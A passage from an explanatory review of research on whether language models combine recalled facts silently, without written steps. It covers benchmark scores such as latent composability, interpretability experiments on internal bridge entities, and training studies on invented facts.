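The score that Yang and colleagues calculate from what remains is called latent composability:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{known pairs with a correct two-hop answer}}{\text{all known pairs}}.$$

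A known pair is a two-hop question for which the model answers both of its single-hop questions correctly. Both counts exclude the guessable and unusable cases.

Suppose a model takes 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 600. It answers 90 of the 600 correctly without writing any steps. For 30 of the 90, it also gives the right answer when the head entity is missing, and for another 10 it writes the bridge entity first. Excluding these 40 leaves 50 correct answers out of 560, so latent composability is 8.9%. Without the exclusions, it would be 90 out of 600, or 15%, which corresponds to a compositionality gap of 85%.

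The exclusions probably make the score a little too low, since they remove only correct answers. A model might work out the year and recall the host country, yet get no credit because it would have guessed the same country anyway. For a test meant to establish that latent reasoning happens at all, a score that is too low is safer than one that is too high.

### What the models of 2024 could do

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, with these results for two of the strongest:

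| Latent composability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Country as bridge entity | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year as bridge entity | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are close to the year scores because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity, and only 166 have a country. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset made up mostly of country questions would have made the models look much stronger, so the figure of about 8% shouldn't be read as a general measure of how often these models combined facts.

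The country result is more surprising, and it rests on a narrow set of questions. In 138 of the 166, the model has to identify the country where a university is located and then give that country's national anthem, numeric code or founding year. In case their document search had missed some shortcuts, Yang and colleagues removed every country question for which Google Search found a page containing both the head entity and the answer. Among the five models with enough questions left to measure, latent composability fell by an average of only 3% of its previous value. Missed shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes.

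It is unclear why country questions are so much easier than year questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text may combine facts about countries more often, which would give models practice in chaining them, but they have not tested this. They did find clearer internal traces of the bridge entity for country questions than for year questions in one smaller model.

Most of the difficulty disappeared when the models could write out their steps. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with a chain of thought and 7.6% without one. There were almost no questions that a model answered correctly without a chain of thought but incorrectly with one. The type of bridge entity also mattered much less when the models wrote out their steps.

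Yang and colleagues think the main benefit comes from writing down the bridge entity. Once "1984" is part of the text, the model can process it from the first layer onwards. If the model works out the year silently, the result may appear only after the layers that could have used it to recall the Olympic host. Two other results fit this explanation. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step internally didn't help, and it scored 6.1%. In 96% of its failures with a chain of thought, the same model had written the wrong bridge entity.

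Larger models were only slightly better at silent reasoning. On questions where both models knew the facts, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points. Written reasoning improved much more with size.

### How much the precautions matter

To measure the effect of the filtering, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. They also kept the guessable and unusable cases. Average latent composability was about three times as high, and every model they could compare scored higher.

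This is good evidence that careless testing overstates latent reasoning, but weaker evidence about how often the models used shortcuts. People and universities that appear in the same documents as the answer are probably better known on average, and a model may be better at chaining facts about well-known things. Some of the correct answers that the filtering removed could therefore have come from multi-step computation.

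Conversely, some shortcuts may have survived the filtering, because the 4.8 billion documents are only a substitute for each model's actual training text. OLMo 7B, a small open model, avoids this problem because its developers published its training text in order, along with snapshots of the model during training. Yang and colleagues selected questions whose head entity and answer never appeared together in a training sequence, then tested 557 snapshots on them.

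At some point in training, OLMo had learned both single facts behind 110 of the two-hop questions, not counting those where it seemed to be guessing. It answered 13 of the 110 correctly in at least one snapshot. For 12 of those 13, it began to do so only after it had learned both facts, which is the order we would expect if it was combining them.

A model that gets 557 chances at a question could get it right once by luck. Yang and colleagues partly guarded against this by dropping any question that looked guessable in any snapshot. Thirteen successes are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a small model can sometimes combine facts that never appeared together in its training text.

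Researchers can control the training text even more tightly by inventing the facts, as *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) does. But models may handle invented facts differently from those they learn in ordinary training.

### Questions built from unrelated numbers

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that language models were particularly bad at chaining recalled facts without written steps. His fuller results, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), were more favourable, at least for the best models.

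Greenblatt limits memorised answers by connecting unrelated facts. One of his questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43, add it to 1900, and recall the winner for 1943. Few people would have a reason to link technetium with that chemist through this sum. Other questions start from someone's age at death, or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress, and use that number to pick out an element, a state or an award winner.

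He also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. He also avoided descriptions that work almost as names. For example, Andrew Johnson is so often introduced as "the 17th US president" that a model may recognise him from the phrase without recalling him in a separate step.

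The model must answer immediately, and any explanation before the answer counts as an error. Greenblatt did allow filler, however, and in the main version of the test the numbers from 1 to 300 come between the question and the answer.

| Correct answers | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
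| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Every model in the study was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models didn't always score higher, since Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5.

The filler gives the network 300 more positions at which to compute, but it can't serve as a hidden chain of thought, because it contains no information about the question and the model doesn't choose it. It also doesn't allow a longer chain of steps, because a vector at any of these positions passes through the same number of layers. Filler may give the model more opportunities to recall each fact early enough to use it, though Greenblatt's results don't establish how it helps.

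These percentages don't measure latent composability, because Greenblatt counts correct answers among all the questions, including any for which the model doesn't know the facts. That probably makes little difference for the strongest models, since Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full set when it could reason in writing. A more important difference from SOCRATES is that Yang and colleagues searched billions of documents, while Greenblatt assumes the questions are too odd for anyone to have written down the combination. Press and colleagues relied on a similar assumption, which proved unreliable. The assumption is safer for Greenblatt's questions, because their combinations are far more arbitrary than a celebrity and a capital city, but a document search would still be a useful check.

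Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and marked the answer wrong if the service returned any reasoning. The model might still have reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the score at a little under 10%, and points out that a model with hidden written steps should also have done well on four-hop questions.

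Greenblatt also used his method to check a prediction. In January 2023, Leo Gao had suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps, and he set up two public questions to test this. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

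The harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did. Both questions had been public for about three years by then, so they are poor evidence against memorisation. On a new set of questions like the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%.

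### Whether the difficulty lies in recall or in chaining

A model could fail a two-hop question because it can't use one result to find another, or because it can't recall the facts quickly enough. To separate these causes, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of facts for each step, such as physics laureates by year, so that it only had to match entries. When he repeated the question and tables in the prompt, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it can follow chains of this length without writing out the steps when the prompt contains the facts, and its trouble with the original questions must come largely from having to recall them.

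Much smaller models can't reliably follow even a short chain in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The paper tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The transformers among them got about half right, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. Changing the wording or the subject didn't help much. For models of this size, a low score on a question like those in SOCRATES could reflect poor chaining as well as poor recall.

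The larger models' scores depend heavily on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt used a narrower set of facts that he expected models to recall more easily, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's score unexpectedly fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it is unusually good at recalling award winners, who don't appear in the narrower set. Like the difference between countries and years in SOCRATES, these results make it hard to speak of a single two-hop ability that a model has or lacks.

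### Models from later in 2026

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors later measured silent reasoning more broadly, testing 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any steps. They estimated how long each task takes a person, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure for frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks that allowed written reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the years after GPT-4, when most of the improvement came from written reasoning.

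GPT-6 Astra was then well above this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all. Without these, the same calculation on the short-answer tasks gives two and a half hours.

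The benchmark closest to two-hop questions is N-hop lookup. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on it, and Astra scored 100%, with chains of up to ten steps. The post doesn't describe the task, but the name suggests that the model looks up facts in the prompt, as in Greenblatt's experiment with tables. If so, the result shows that Astra can follow long chains silently, but not how well it can recall the facts from memory.

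The gap between silent and written reasoning that Yang and colleagues found in 2024 therefore may not hold for current models. But these broader tests don't screen out shortcuts as SOCRATES does. Ward and colleagues say their benchmarks include some factual recall, so even their main figure doesn't measure only reasoning.

### Back to ordinary questions

A dataset like SOCRATES includes only questions for which a direct association is unlikely. A high score on it is evidence that a model has a working multi-step route. The score doesn't measure how much the model relies on that route when a direct association is also available, as it is for most questions people ask.

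SOCRATES would exclude the Dallas question because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. Even a score of 80% on the screened country questions doesn't show which route contributes more to the answer "Austin".

A low test score is just as hard to apply to ordinary questions. The test records only the model's answer, so a multi-step route that raises the right answer from tenth place to second counts as a failure. On an ordinary question, a weak association might be enough to move the same answer into first place. The multi-step route would then have contributed most of the model's score for an answer that it could not have produced alone. Detecting this requires measurements inside the network.

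## Reading and altering the intermediate step inside pretrained models

When a model completes the Dallas sentence by way of Texas, some state in its middle layers should represent Texas. Researchers can look for that state, or change it and see whether the answer changes too. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, did both on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, they could read the intermediate fact from the network for nearly every question. On others, they found almost no sign of it, even though the model answered correctly.

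Each of the 18 tasks has the form $g(f(x))$. In one, $x$ is a film, $f$ gives its director and $g$ gives the director's year of birth, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. Another task goes from a landmark to its country to that country's capital, and another from an English word to its antonym to the Spanish for the antonym. Some tasks are arithmetic, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result.

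Each prompt consists of ten solved examples and a new input, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out instructions because a phrase like "the birth year of the director of" might push the model towards taking the steps in order. Their results may therefore understate how often models take the steps on ordinary questions, which usually state both relations.

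Most of the analysis concerns a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Khandelwal and Pavlick kept only questions where this model got both the single steps and their combination right, and only tasks with at least ten such questions. That left 12 of the 18 tasks.

### Tasks with and without a visible intermediate

To find the intermediate, they applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the intermediate's rank among all tokens in the vocabulary. They scored it by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. A question's score is the intermediate's highest reciprocal rank at any layer.

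On the task that translates antonyms into Spanish, the intermediate was visible on nearly every question. For "hot", for example, we would expect "cold" to appear in the middle layers before "frío" replaces it. On the film task, the director hardly ever appeared. Across all the tasks, 82% of questions scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the share was between 77% and 85%. Khandelwal and Pavlick don't report the overall split between these two groups, which would mean little because it would depend on their choice of tasks.

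The intermediate result was more visible in some sums than in similar ones, depending on whether the number to be added was 10 or 100. With 100, the scores were spread fairly evenly instead of bunching at the extremes.

Visibility of the intermediate was only weakly related to accuracy, accounting for about 22% of its variation across tasks. On several tasks, the intermediate was clearly visible even when the final answer was wrong. So the model can compute "cold" and still fail to output "frío". It can also give Scorsese's year of birth with no readable trace of Scorsese.

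### When a constant shift gives the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the difference depends on how training has arranged the model's vectors. A token has one vector at the input, its embedding, and another in the unembedding matrix. Suppose that on some task the same shift $b$ takes every input to its answer:

$$y \approx x + b.$$

The network then needs no intermediate fact. Once attention has copied $x$ to the last position, the layers only have to add $b$.

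For each task, they estimated $b$ by averaging $y - x$ over 100 examples, which gives the least-squares fit. They then measured the cosine similarity between $x + b$ and $y$ on the remaining examples.

Some invented vectors with two numbers each show why this could work for films and fail for antonyms:

| Input | Correct output | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older film (1, 0) | Earlier birth year (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
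| Newer film (3, 0) | Later birth year (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| "hot" (1, 0) | "frío" (−1, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| "cold" (−1, 0) | "caliente" (1, 2) | (2, 2) |

Both films need the same shift, so a third film at (2, 0) goes to (2, 2), a year between the other two. The antonyms need different shifts, which average (0, 2). Adding this average to "hot" gives (1, 2), the vector for "caliente". This translates the word without reversing its meaning, and the cosine similarity with the right answer is only 0.6. No single shift can get both words right, because turning "hot" into "cold" requires the opposite change from turning "cold" into "hot".

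In Llama 3, the better a constant shift fitted a task, the less often the intermediate step was visible. The fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, close to the average of 66% across the models tested. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relation as a single fact when training has given that relation a convenient geometry, and otherwise works through the steps.

This explanation of what sets the balance between the two routes is appealing but thinly supported. The correlation rests on only 12 tasks, three of which involve translating antonyms. With another decoding method, the figure fell from 65% to 30%. How well a shift fit the second step alone accounted for 51%, so the geometry of the combined relation may not be what matters. Nobody changed the geometry to test whether the processing changed with it.

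Cosine similarity can also be high when the vector is wrong. If the right vector for the third film were (3, 2) rather than (2, 2), the similarity would still be 0.98. A shift could score well if it only moved the vector somewhere among the birth years. Khandelwal and Pavlick also represent each answer by its first token, and in Llama 3 the first token of a four-digit year probably covers only the first three digits.

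### Why an unseen intermediate may still be there

The logit lens would miss Scorsese if the model represented him in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding can't decode. It also checks only the first token of the intermediate. For "cold" that is the whole word, but for Scorsese it is presumably "Martin", a name many other people have. The antonym and film tasks may therefore differ partly because the logit lens detects some intermediates more easily than others.

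*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used a decoder called Patchscopes, which takes a vector from one run of the model and inserts it at the end of a second prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continues the text, and if it writes about John Lennon, the researchers conclude that the vector encoded Lennon. Patchscopes found intermediate entities in early layers where projecting the vector onto the vocabulary did not rank them near the top.

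Patchscopes can make the opposite error and place a fact earlier than the model computed it. The inserted vector passes through many layers of the model again, and those layers may compute that the performer of "Imagine" is Lennon even if the first run had not yet done so when the vector was taken.

With the sums, the model may take steps that nobody looked for. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed for either order, since a model could double 699 first and then add 20, but they acknowledged that it might use another algorithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. If Llama 3 does something similar, 709 may never appear, even though the model has not memorised the answer.

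Activation patching avoids some of these problems. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from a question that asks for a German antonym and inserted it into one that asks for a Spanish antonym. Suppose the first question is about "happy" and the second about "hot". If the inserted state represents "sad" and later layers translate whatever they receive, the answer should move from "frío" towards "triste", the Spanish for "sad". The experiment that replaced Texas with California relied on the same reasoning.

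On questions with a visible intermediate, the original Spanish answer lost 0.95 on average on the paper's measure of the prediction, and the Spanish word for the other antonym gained 0.20. The German word for the other antonym gained slightly more, 0.24, so the state also carried either the German answer or something that made the model produce German. The effects were smaller for questions about companies. In the sums, the patch seemed to carry the other question's finished answer rather than an intermediate.

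The patch generally had less effect on questions without a visible intermediate, as we would expect if the model answers them directly. But Khandelwal and Pavlick used the questions with visible intermediates to choose where to insert the state. If the model resolves the director at a different layer or position in the other questions, the patch could have had no effect on them.

### Whether recalling the bridge changes the answer

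*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study by the five researchers who later built SOCRATES. It tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The study examined whether the description triggers recall of Wonder inside the model, and whether stronger recall brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt asks for Wonder's mother by naming him.

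To test the first step, they replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller" and used the logit lens to compare how strongly the model recalled Wonder. At the best layer, recall was stronger with the original prompt in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. Because the song title alone could trigger recall of Wonder, they also ran a test that kept the song and changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". Recall was then stronger with the original prompt in 63% of cases for the smallest model and 76% for the largest.

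The test of the second step compares the model's next-word probabilities for the full prompt, $p_2$, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. Yang and colleagues define consistency as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one distribution predicts the other badly. The score doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct. A model that is wrong about Wonder's mother can still be wrong in the same way on both prompts.

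They then shifted the model's internal state in the direction that most increased its recall of Wonder. Consistency rose in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the small, medium and large models. This is better than chance but weaker than the evidence for the first step, and it did not improve with model size. The test records only whether consistency rose or fell, so it doesn't show how much the answer depends on recalling Wonder.

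For the smallest model, both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases. Yang and colleagues compare this with 25% by chance, but two unrelated tests that succeed 71% and 64% of the time would both succeed in about 45% of cases. The joint figure therefore adds very little evidence that the two steps work together.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the type of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, more recall meant more consistency in 82% to 89% of cases. This fits the later finding that models chain facts much better when the intermediate step is a country than when it is a year.

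### A second lookup that comes too late

Biran and colleagues proposed a reason why the second step might fail. Their questions include "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped questions that a model could still answer without the song or without "the performer of". They then compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts.

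Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to examine correct answers from a 40-layer version of Llama 2. They first detected the bridge entity at around layer 8, at the last token of the head entity, and they detected the answer at around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. In all six models they tested, they also detected relevant information moving between these two positions in at least 78% of the correct cases.

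As with the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, the model may get the first result too late for the second lookup. If it stores the fact about Lennon's wife in layers 10 to 15 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 17, it has already passed those layers.

A comparison of timing gives this idea only modest support. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, by at most three layers and in one model by only 0.2 of a layer. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

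Biran and colleagues used a more direct test, which they call back-patching. They recorded the state at one layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same prompt, and let the model continue. This lets the early layers run again with information that the later layers computed. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

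Those figures are upper bounds, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Some of the corrections could be luck, especially where the right answer was already a close second. To rule this out, we would need to know how often patching in an unrelated state corrects the answer in the same number of attempts. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

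### Answering with the bridge entity

A model can also favor the intermediate entity over the final answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer is Leopold, Mozart's father, and two possible wrong answers are Maria, his mother, and Constanze, his wife. Across 568 questions of this kind about people, the right answer ranked highest of the three in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (here Maria) in 42.4%, and the person's own spouse or other relation (here Constanze) in 5.3%.

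Word order helps explain why the model favors the bridge entity so strongly. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at the word "mother" can't depend on the later word "spouse". That state is identical to its state in "Mozart's mother is", and its upper layers prepare to output "Maria". When later positions copy information from those layers, they receive the person required for the next lookup, but the copied information also pushes the model strongly towards outputting her name.

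In the failures that Yu and colleagues examined, this copying happened at around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers contain some knowledge about Maria's husband and raise the score of "Leopold", but they raise the score of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree with Biran and colleagues that the second lookup comes late, but they find that it still takes place and that its result scores lower than the result of the first.

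Their remedy, back attention, adds a small trained component that lets an early layer attend to the states of later ones. It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on two-hop questions from 11.5% to 47.8%. The baseline was the original model, so some of the gain may come from training on this kind of question rather than from the new connection.

These errors show that an inconsistent answer does not prove that a model used a shortcut. A model that answers "Maria" contradicts its own answer to a direct question about Maria's husband. But it took the first step correctly and failed to finish the second, rather than using an association between Mozart and the answer or guessing from the wording.

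### Several candidates at once

The multi-step route described so far involves one bridge entity, but Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found signs that a model can carry several at once. When they asked a model for the first letter of the colour of a banana, the middle layers activated "yellow", "brown" and "green", and the later layers activated "y", "b" and "g" in a similar order of strength.

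For a larger test, they used 6,547 of the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had written, all of which go through the person's country of birth. They recorded the logits of 117 countries at a middle layer and tried to predict the logits of the possible answers at the last layer. The model of the second step is a single matrix for each type of question:

$$\vec{A}_2 = Q_2 \vec{A}_1.$$

Here $\vec{A}_1$ lists the country logits and $\vec{A}_2$ the answer logits. For calling codes, the entry of $Q_2$ that connects France to the digit 3 should be positive, so that any activation of France makes that digit more likely. From about two thirds of the way through the network, the country logits explained more than half the variation in the answer logits on average. In one model, they explained 86% of the variation for calling codes.

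This is a correlation, and Shalev and colleagues say they have not shown causation. A celebrity's name could activate France and the French calling code through separate direct associations and produce the same pattern. They partly addressed this by inventing 100 people, about whom the model could have learned nothing. The matrices fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variation. An invented name may suggest a country, but it is very unlikely to have a learned association with a calling code, so this is better evidence that the countries contribute to the answer.

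A model might give Texas most of the weight and Oklahoma a little. In that case, whether it computed the intermediate step has no simple yes-or-no answer. The method can't handle years, which lack a clear single token.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models work through the hops in order. They gave GPT-J and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 questions with up to four hops and used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became readable. If the models worked in order, the answer should become readable after the first bridge entity. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

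Liu and colleagues write that two-hop questions show no such inversion. That is true on average, but their count for Llama 3 includes individual two-hop questions that do show it. Among questions for which both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of those with two hops, 46% with three and 70% with four.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers and may name a common country or city by chance. When they filtered out the less relevant readings, the average gap on four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, though in GPT-J the first bridge entity still came before the answer on average. They also kept only questions the model answered correctly, which may include some it guessed from the wording. A guessed answer would be readable early because the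 model wouldn't need the intermediate steps to reach it.

They propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts, including the final answer, and that attention in later layers selects from them. To test whether this early recall affects the output, they disturbed the head entity's vector, then copied the resulting activations into a normal run at one layer and position at a time. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers near the end of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the head entity's position did, and this effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the head entity's position mattered much more. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore appears to depend more on early recall, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

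### Where the two accounts differ

The step-by-step account and the recall account can explain many of the same results:

| Result | Step by step | Broad recall, then selection |
|---|---|---|
| Back-patching repairs some errors | Early layers get a second chance to look up the next fact | The inserted state strengthens early recall of the answer |
| A model knows both facts but fails | The first result arrives too late, or drowns out the second | The full question prompts too little recall, or attention fails to select the answer |
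| Written steps help | The next lookup can start from the first layer | The written bridge entity makes the answer easier to recall |
| The answer is readable before the bridge entity | A shortcut or a guess must be present | The model recalled the answer without waiting for the bridge entity |

The antonym patches and the replacement of Texas with California support the step-by-step account, at least for those prompts, because early recall of the original answer can't explain why the answer changes to match the swapped intermediate. Early recall better explains the results for four-hop questions in Llama 3, where the answer appears first, which would not happen if the model followed a strict sequence.

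The accounts are not really exclusive, because Liu and colleagues include the step-by-step route in their own. They write the probability of an answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over internal paths:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x).$$

One path $\pi$ goes through each hop in turn, and another recalls the answer directly. The equation resembles the idea of parallel routes, but it averages probabilities, whereas the routes in a residual stream add to logits. It is also hard to refute, because if the weights $P(\pi \mid x)$ can take any value, some choice will fit almost any result, whether or not the intermediate is visible. It becomes testable only if researchers can determine the weights independently, for instance by controlling which facts and combinations a model saw in training.

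## Training models on known facts to see which route they learn

An experimenter who writes all of a model's training data knows exactly which facts and combinations of facts it contains, without having to search billions of documents. If the data include the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but no direct link between Dallas and Austin, the model can't have memorised the answer to the two-hop question of what the capital of Dallas's state is. The experimenter can also include the direct link for some cities, leave it out for others and compare the results. Invented facts work best, because the model can't have learned them anywhere else.

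### Memorised answers first, a two-step circuit later

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities. Each entity has 20 relations that lead to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 single facts. The training data included all of these and a sample of two-hop facts. The two-hop facts drew on only 95% of the single facts (the combined facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own.

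The main experiment had 7.2 two-hop facts for every combined fact. The model had fitted over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it never got more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions right, even when they used only combined facts. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as many steps, and accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term grokking for improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data.

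The logit lens and activation patching showed that, in the final model, the first five layers find the bridge entity and hold it at the position of the first relation. The last three layers combine it with the second relation to find the answer. Before grokking, swapping out the middle-layer state at that position had very little effect on the answer, although the logit lens could already read the bridge entity from it. Wang and colleagues infer that the early model mostly used a shortcut, linking each whole question straight to its answer.

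They explain the change by counting what each solution has to store:

| | Memorised answers | Two-step circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Two-hop facts | 273,600 | 0 |
| Second copies of single facts, in later layers | 0 | up to 38,000 |
| Total | 313,600 | up to 78,000 |

Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that needs less storage. The count is only a rough stand-in for what weight decay penalises, but Wang and colleagues could test predictions based on it. As predicted, the change came earlier with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop facts per single fact. At a ratio of 18 to 1, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. Adding more facts without changing the ratio had no such effect.

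The ratio counts distinct combinations, so repeating one doesn't change it. A model that sees Dallas and Austin together in twenty documents has twenty chances to memorise that pair. But if twenty questions each start from a different Texan city and ask for the state capital, it is more efficient to store the capital of Texas once and look it up each time. We therefore expect repetition to favour the shortcut and variety to favour the multi-step route.

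### Why it matters which layers store a fact

The two-step circuit never worked for pairs of isolated facts, and accuracy on those questions was still zero after 2 million training steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to isolated facts lacking the second copies shown in the table. Training leads the model to copy a fact into its later layers only if some two-hop training fact uses it as the second step. An isolated fact stays in the early layers, which the model has already passed through by the time it finds the bridge entity.

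A second task supports this explanation. When the model compared two entities, for example by age, it could look up both facts in parallel in the early layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and it handled isolated facts well.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the two-hop experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and added questions that mix the two kinds of fact. They took this division from *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025).

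| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% |
| Combined | Isolated | near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | near zero |

So the outcome depends on the second fact. An isolated first fact does little harm because the model gradually learns to represent a bridge entity the same way, whichever fact led to it. Zhang and colleagues showed this by taking the model's state for a bridge entity reached through one fact and inserting it into a question that reached the same entity through another. As training went on, the swap left the answer unchanged more and more often.

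Zhang and colleagues' account of the second fact goes a little further than Wang and colleagues'. When a model learns a single fact, its early layers find the answer and its later layers only have to turn it into an output, so the later layers are not trained to look the fact up. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the entity in the last three layers, the model still answered most single-fact questions, but blocking attention to the bridge entity in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

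This suggests fixing the problem by making the early and late halves of the network share the same weights, so that a fact learned by one half is available to the other. With this looped design, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated. When both facts were isolated, it rose to 84%, although an appendix gives about 60%. In a version with natural sentences built from a public database, accuracy was 79% with only the second fact isolated and 66% with both.

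*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) changes the training data instead of the network. It presents single facts in the position where a two-hop question would need them for its second step, and reports that GPT-2-like models can then combine facts they have seen only in isolation. The way the training text presents a fact can therefore affect whether a model can combine it with others.

### Teaching invented facts to pretrained models

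These small models were trained only on their invented world. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four models that had already had ordinary pretraining: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question would then be where Russ's spouse was born.

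The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The other 243 pairs appeared only as single facts, in separate documents and in 30 different wordings. The models recalled these single facts and did well on two-hop questions about them when they could write out their steps, but all four models scored at chance when they could not.

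Balesni and colleagues could also test the two open models, Llama and Qwen, for a multi-step route too weak to change the answer. They found no sign of one, since the models gave the right answer no higher probability than an answer taken at random from another question.

They also tried to rule out the possibility that the facts were in the wrong layers. If facts were scattered at random, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by luck, and the models should have got about half the questions right. To force the right order in Llama, they trained only the early layers on the first fact in each pair and only later layers on the second, but the model still failed. In another experiment, they rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones, so the results could not show whether a correct bridge entity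 would have helped.

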